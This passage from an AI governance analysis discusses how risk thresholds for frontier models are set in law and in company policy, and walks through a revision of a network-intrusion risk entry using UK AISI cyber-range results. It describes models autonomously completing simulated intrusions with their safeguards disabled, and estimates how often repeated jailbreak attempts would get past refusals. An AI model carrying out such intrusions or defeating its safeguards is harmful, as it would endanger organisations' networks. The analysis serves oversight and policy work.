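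One advantage of leaving out the attacker is that "50 deaths" won't change meaning over the next ten years, as "non-expert" might. But a large fall in the attacker threshold for an ordinary crime could leave a developer's duties under the definition unchanged, because SB 53 counts property damage from a single incident. If AI let untrained people carry out 1,000 ransomware attacks that each did $4 million of damage, the total would be $4 billion, but no single attack would come near the legal figure.

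SB 53 lets large developers set their own capability thresholds. They must publish a framework explaining how they set and assess those thresholds, and review it at least once a year. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new text and their justification within 30 days. A developer can therefore revise its description of an attacker at any time if it explains the change, but only the legislature can change the law's figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

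New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and changing its definitions also takes an act of the state legislature. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor can check whether a company tested its model against the attacker in its policy, but only if the policy describes one.

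The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice comes closest to an attacker threshold. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's descriptions of weapons and hacking risks include significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors. To judge whether a model does this, a developer has to know how high the barriers were before, but the code doesn't give a figure or a date to measure from. The European Commission's AI Office can organise a revision of the code without amending the Act, so the EU could adopt a better definition sooner than the three US states.

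Some developers now keep separate documents for legal requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers those of California and the EU code, and OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for both. The newer document includes harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion category that OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic likewise uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in its main policy and handles statutory definitions elsewhere. An attack that killed 100 people could be catastrophic under California law but fall far short of OpenAI's "severe harm". Anyone adopting a revised entry has to check both documents, because the revision may affect only one of them.

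### Citing a dated version or the current one

A policy or law that relies on a taxonomy can name a particular version or refer to whichever version is current.

| Citation | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| A dated version | Everyone knows what the rule requires, and can look it up years later | The rule keeps an attacker threshold that has become wrong |
| "The current version" | A corrected threshold applies immediately | The maintainers can change a company's duties without its consent, by mistake or under pressure |
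| A dated version, with a deadline for considering each new one | Someone has to decide, and outsiders can see the decision | The company can decide badly, and the rule is out of date until it does |

Citing "the current version" of a taxonomy is risky. When MITRE narrowed TA0005, any contract that cited it this way would have changed without renegotiation. In a law, such a citation would also let a private group of maintainers alter legal duties that a legislature is supposed to set. US federal agencies already have to name a specific edition when they make an outside standard part of a regulation.

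A dated citation with a deadline suits company policies best. The policy would name the entry and its version, and give the company 30 days to adopt or reject each new major version. Until the company decided, it would apply whichever version called for stronger safeguards. It could reject a revision it thought was wrong, but would have to publish its reasons.

A statute should specify only the harmful outcome it covers and require developers to keep a dated description of the attackers they plan for. The description belongs in the developer's framework or a regulator's guidance, which the developer or regulator can change in weeks. If a legislature wrote a description such as "a novice with $2,000" into law, it would probably need to amend the law before the next election.

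### Adopting a revision

Existing policies specify who makes changes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic publishes the new text by the day it takes effect and lists what changed. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews descriptions of how each harm could happen and recommends safeguards. Company leaders accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

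The published rules for changing Anthropic's policy don't distinguish between loosening safeguards and tightening them. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. It had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic (2026) lists this as a minor revision. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that the harms in question involved large numbers of users, who were more likely to get around the safeguards than to steal anything. That argument is plausible, but the change removed a whole class of attackers eight days before Anthropic first applied the standard to a model. Readers of the changelog would have needed to know this to see why the change mattered.

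A procedure for adopting revised entries should therefore begin by determining whether the change tightens or loosens the entry. The staff member responsible lists every attacker, harm and release condition that the old text covered, and checks whether the new text still covers each one with safeguards at least as strong. If any item fails this check, the change counts as a loosening, even if other parts of it are stricter. Anthropic's new wording for novel weapons would need this check because it changed both the attacker and the amount of help.

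When the skill required to cause a harm falls from "expert" to "novice", more people can cause it, which is normally a reason for stronger safeguards. But a company with a clause like OpenAI's might use the same revision to argue that its safeguards no longer make a difference. The procedure therefore has to be based on what will happen to the safeguards, not just on whether the required skill rose or fell.

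| Step | If safeguards get stronger or stay the same | If any safeguard gets weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | The taxonomy's maintainers, any employee or an outside researcher | The same people, with a named executive responsible for the proposal |
| Evidence | One sound trial, or a realistic automated test | A repeated trial with people trying to get around the defence, and a check that no other route is open |
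| Who decides | The officer responsible for the safety policy | The board, after a written opinion from a reviewer with no financial interest in the company |
| When it applies | Immediately | After 30 days' public notice, and never to a model already in testing |
| What the company publishes | Old and new text, the entry's version, the evidence and the models affected | The same, plus a list of the attackers and harms no longer covered and the baseline used |
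| Later check | The change lapses after 90 days unless the board confirms it | The company reports after six months on any misuse the old safeguard would have stopped |

The periods are suggestions, and a small developer could use an outside adviser where the table requires a board. The ban on applying a looser rule to a model already in testing matters most, because without it a company that sees a worrying result can loosen the threshold instead of changing the model.

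The 90-day lapse keeps safeguards from only ever increasing when the rules for loosening them are slower than the rules for tightening them. A safety officer who can act alone will sometimes overreact to a weak result, and biologists or security researchers will lose access to something useful. If nobody can defend the restriction to the board in that time, it should end. The board should treat that expiry as the end of a temporary measure rather than a loosening, because the slower rules would otherwise keep every hasty restriction in place.

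Anyone who took part in the decision should be able to attach a written objection to the record, with or without their name, and the decision-maker should have to answer it in writing. Anthropic sends internal feedback on its risk reports to the board and the Trust, and asks outside reviewers to state where they disagree. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of test results and the advisory group's recommendation. Neither arrangement guarantees that the public will learn if an expert inside the company opposed a change.

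The company should publish at least the number of objections, the substance of each and the company's reply, leaving out any detail that would help an attacker. Each objector should also name a result that would prove the objection right, such as novices succeeding in a trial with the weaker filter. If that result later appears, the company has to reopen the decision without waiting for the next review.

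## Revising one entry from start to finish

Public test results relevant to the network-intrusion entry now cover models from GPT-4o to those of November 2026, which is enough to follow the entry through a whole revision. The version history below and the identifier NET-01 are invented, but the test results and official advice behind each change are real. The required success rate stays at 10% throughout.

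Most of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks that a model must attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the range's network is small and undefended, and the model starts with access to it.

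### Version 1.0, January 2024

The first version has a single route, and AI plays no part in it.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Harm and success rate | Copying files out of a medium-sized company's network, in at least 1 attempt in 10 |
| Routes | A: one proficient person, no AI skill, own equipment, $10,000, three weeks |
| Discovery or repetition | Reuses published flaws |
| Tools assumed | Free hacking tools |
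| What the model supplies | Nothing the route depends on |
| Hardest remaining step | Moving through the network after the break-in |
| Evidence | Incident reports |
| Confidence | High |
| Dates | True and checked in January 2024 |

That month the NCSC expected the threat up to 2025 to come from attackers improving their existing methods. A later test suggests that the entry stayed correct for the rest of the year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that an August 2024 version of GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 out of 32 steps. GPT-4o had a budget of 10 million tokens, a tenth of what later models got. But the larger budget improved results by at most 59%, which would have brought GPT-4o to fewer than three steps.

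### Version 1.1, June 2026

No model completed the range until April 2026. The scores below come from the same paper, and all except GPT-4o's are for 100 million tokens. The last column gives the true success rates consistent with each result at 95% confidence, calculated from the completions.

| Model | Date | Average steps | Full completions | Plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
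| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

The Mythos result changed within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported 3 completions in 10, and AISI then got 6 in 10 from a newer version of the same model. AISI's later post also reports 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5 instead of 2. The maintainers should therefore record which version AISI tested and when, because "Mythos Preview" alone is too vague.

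Mythos passes the 10% mark, since even the low end of its interval is 26%. But Anthropic had kept it from general release, so most attackers couldn't use it. GPT-5.5 was on sale, but the low end of its interval is 3%, or 7% with the later score, both below the mark. The network also had no defenders. The maintainers therefore leave the skill requirement unchanged and record their doubts.

| Field | Value in version 1.1 | Reason |
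|---|---|---|
| Harm, Route A, discovery, tools | Unchanged | A proficient person can still do this without AI |
| What the model supplies | Possibly every step after the break-in | Two models have completed the range |
| Hardest remaining step | Without AI, unchanged. With AI, probably getting in and avoiding detection | The range tests neither |
| Evidence | Adds AISI's scores, with model versions and the token budget | A later reader has to be able to repeat the comparison |
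| Confidence | High that Route A works, low that it is the easiest route | An easier route may exist, but only for people with Mythos |
| Would settle the question | A model that attackers can get, with a lower bound of at least 10% on a better-defended network | The doubt needs a named measurement |
| Dates | Checked in June 2026 | |

### A trigger based on the first completion

In July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposed a rule for developers based on this range. Before testing, the developer fixes the number of runs, the token budget (100 million) and the software that connects the model to its tools. It must then add safeguards if the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval for the rate of full completions is above zero.

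The lower end of that interval for 2 completions in 10 is the success rate p at which 2 or more would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.025

The upper end is the rate at which 2 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ + 45p²(1 − p)⁸ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.556

This gives the paper's interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.56. The paper bases the trigger on the lower end so that the decision doesn't depend on "a single noisy draw", but a single completion is still enough to meet it. With 1 completion in n runs, the lower end is 1 − 0.975^(1/n), which is 0.0025 for 10 runs and 0.000025 for 1,000. The lower end is zero only if every run fails, so the trigger is the same as "the model completed the range at least once".

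Fixing the number of runs matters much more, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 14% chance of setting off the trigger in 3 runs, 40% in 10 and 92% in 50. A developer that wanted to avoid the trigger could choose a small number, so someone else should choose it. The token budget matters for the same reason. The Decoder reported that results were still improving at the largest budget AISI tried, so a model that fails ten times at 100 million tokens might succeed with more.

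The paper puts the success rate below 5% for models that never completed the range, but 10 failures are consistent with a true rate of up to 31%. Bringing that upper limit below 5% would take 72 failures in a row. The low step counts are better evidence that the older models were far from finishing.

One completion is a good reason to review a taxonomy entry, but not to change its value. Requiring the interval's lower bound to exceed 10% instead of zero makes the interval useful, because a model then needs 4 completions in 10 runs.

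### Tests that have reached their ceiling

Cybench, a set of separate hacking exercises, was once a common way to compare models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* excludes it because the best models already score about 93%, so even a much better model could gain only about 7 points. The exercises also don't test whether a model can link many steps, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that it could carry out an intrusion.

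A test can hide a large difference between two models when both score near its maximum. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored 94% and 100% on simulated network attacks. On AISI's next range, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, another hacking benchmark, so that test can't measure further progress either.

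AISI has the same problem with its shorter hacking tasks. It caps each task at 2.5 million tokens, partly because models succeed so often without the cap that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can manage.

### The harder range and the NCSC's advice

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 of 11, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. The lower ends of the intervals for their success rates are 74% and 72%, respectively.

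*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both costs are within the budget of RAND's lowest tier of attacker, so money no longer limits who can run such an attack. Zero Energy took five months to build and reached its ceiling the first time AISI used it. It can still show which of two models is faster or cheaper, but not which succeeds more often.

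The NCSC published advice the same day. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC as saying it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that fall short of official security standards such as Cyber Essentials. It thinks such attacks would probably be detectable, and warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It wants organisations to take whatever they can off the internet and to patch the rest "within hours (rather than days)".

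In its advice, the NCSC considers cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, which covers everything in version 1.0. It also expects downloadable models to reach comparable ability during 2027, because they trail the leading models by four to six months. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, so the earliest date on that estimate is early January 2027.

### Where a reviewer could refuse

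Suppose a maintainer now proposes lowering the skill requirement from "proficient" to "novice" for all medium-sized companies. A reasonable reviewer could refuse.

Zero Energy's network had automated protection but no security team defending it, so the result doesn't show whether a model could stay hidden long enough to finish. Irregular's evaluation suggests that this matters, because GPT-6 Astra scored only 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, and had no success against fully hardened targets. The maintainers should accept this objection and limit the new route to networks where nobody responds to alerts.

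The models also had a head start. AISI meant them to begin outside the network, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup mistake gave them more internal access than intended, though no login details. A real attacker has to get in first. If the agent then succeeds at least 74% of the time, the attacker must get in on about 14% of attempts for the whole intrusion to succeed 10% of the time (0.10 ÷ 0.74). Neither range measures how often attackers get in, so the maintainers should list existing access as a requirement of the route. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, which would help to settle whether the route requires that access.

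The hardest objection to answer is that AISI's specialists set up the models, and AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The models were then given only an objective, so the user needs little hacking skill once the agent is running. But somebody has to install it, connect it to the right tools and notice when it has stalled, so the entry can't say "novice" until a trial includes novices.

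AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't do. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts, so this is only a reason to think that the safeguards raise the skill needed to get hacking help from the model but don't make it impossible.

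Other limitations may instead make the results an underestimate. AISI calls them "a floor, not a ceiling", and Zorz notes that a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve them.

### Version 2.0, December 2026

The maintainers reject "novice" and add a narrower route with a range of skill levels. A reviewer who gave more weight to the safeguards could reasonably keep "proficient" and publish the new evidence as version 1.2.

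| Field | Value in version 2.0 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and success rate | Unchanged | A new definition would break the comparison with earlier versions |
| Routes | A: unchanged. B: one person, "some training" to "proficient", able to set up an agent; existing access to the network; $1,000; one week; only where nobody responds to alerts | Zero Energy results, narrowed after the objections |
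| Discovery or repetition | A: reuses published flaws. B: the agent may find its own way in deeper | Zero Energy had no planted route |
| Tools assumed | A: free hacking tools. B: a model at the level of GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards off or defeated | AISI tested it without safeguards |
| What the model supplies | B: plans and carries out every step after the first access | The models had only an objective |
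| Hardest remaining step | B: getting the first access, and getting a model to cooperate | The tests supplied both |
| Evidence | A: incident reports. B: 11 of 11 and 12 of 12 runs on Zero Energy; NCSC advice of 1 December | First results on a better-defended network |
| Confidence | A: high. B: low, because no trial has tested the users | |
| Dates | A: true in January 2024, checked in December 2026. B: true and checked in December 2026. Next check by 31 January 2027 | Downloadable models may catch up from January |

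The $1,000 is a judgement. The runs themselves cost far less, and the rest is an allowance for buying access and for failed attempts.

### What the change does to expected harm

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates yearly harm by multiplying the number of attempts (N), the chance of success (P) and the harm per success (h). The extra harm from AI is the total with AI minus the total without it, scaled by a factor s for release conditions:

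extra harm = s × (N₁P₁h₁ − N₀P₀h₀)

The factor is 1 when anyone can use the model through its developer's servers. It is lower for restricted access and can be higher for downloadable models.

The entry's new route mainly affects N. Under the paper's assumptions for ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, 20% of attempts succeed and each success causes $550,000 of harm. If there are 1,000 attempts a year, 200 succeed and cause $110 million of harm. If Route B adds 2,000 attempts by newcomers who succeed 10% of the time, there are 200 more successes and the harm doubles to $220 million. The average success rate falls from 20% to about 13%, so anyone who watched only that rate would think attackers were doing worse.

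With s at 1, the extra harm is $110 million. If vetting cut exposure to a twentieth, the extra harm would be $5.5 million. Using the Zero Energy score as P would be a serious mistake. It would set the newcomers' success rate at 100% and raise the estimate of extra harm to $1.1 billion, based on a test with no defenders.

Most of the paper's inputs are guesses, which it calls "author-calibrated priors". They include the number of attempts of each kind, most of the success rates, the harm per success and all the factors for release conditions. The main outside figure is the total for all cybercrime, about $500 billion a year (90% interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion). For one important group of attacks, the paper takes the chance of success from the cyber range The Last Ones, which it acknowledges doesn't directly measure how often real crimes succeed.

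The paper estimates from these inputs that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. About 73% of that comes from phishing and other common crimes, so revising the network-intrusion entry affects only part of the total. The estimate leaves out any help that AI gives defenders. To keep the extra harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. The exact percentage means little, but the estimated extra harm from public access would still exceed $1 billion even if total cybercrime were only $100 billion.

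Attack counts have so far been a poor check on N. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November the NCSC was reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The maintainers should therefore publish the entry without a dollar figure and let anyone who needs one supply their own N and s.

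### The changelog

| Version | Date | Kind | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NET-01 1.0 | 31 January 2024 | New | Entry created with Route A: one proficient person without AI. |
| NET-01 1.1 | 15 June 2026 | Minor | Skill unchanged. Lowered confidence that Route A is the easiest, after the first full completions of AISI's 32-step range (GPT-5.5 2 of 10, Mythos Preview 6 of 10). |
| NET-01 2.0 | 4 December 2026 | Major | Lowered required skill from "proficient" to "some training to proficient" for networks where nobody responds to alerts and the attacker already has access (new Route B, low confidence). Reason: two models solved Zero Energy in all 23 completed runs, with safeguards off. Rejected "novice": no trial of users. Route A unchanged. Review by 31 January 2027, or sooner if a downloadable model completes either range or AISI publishes results from separate starting points. |
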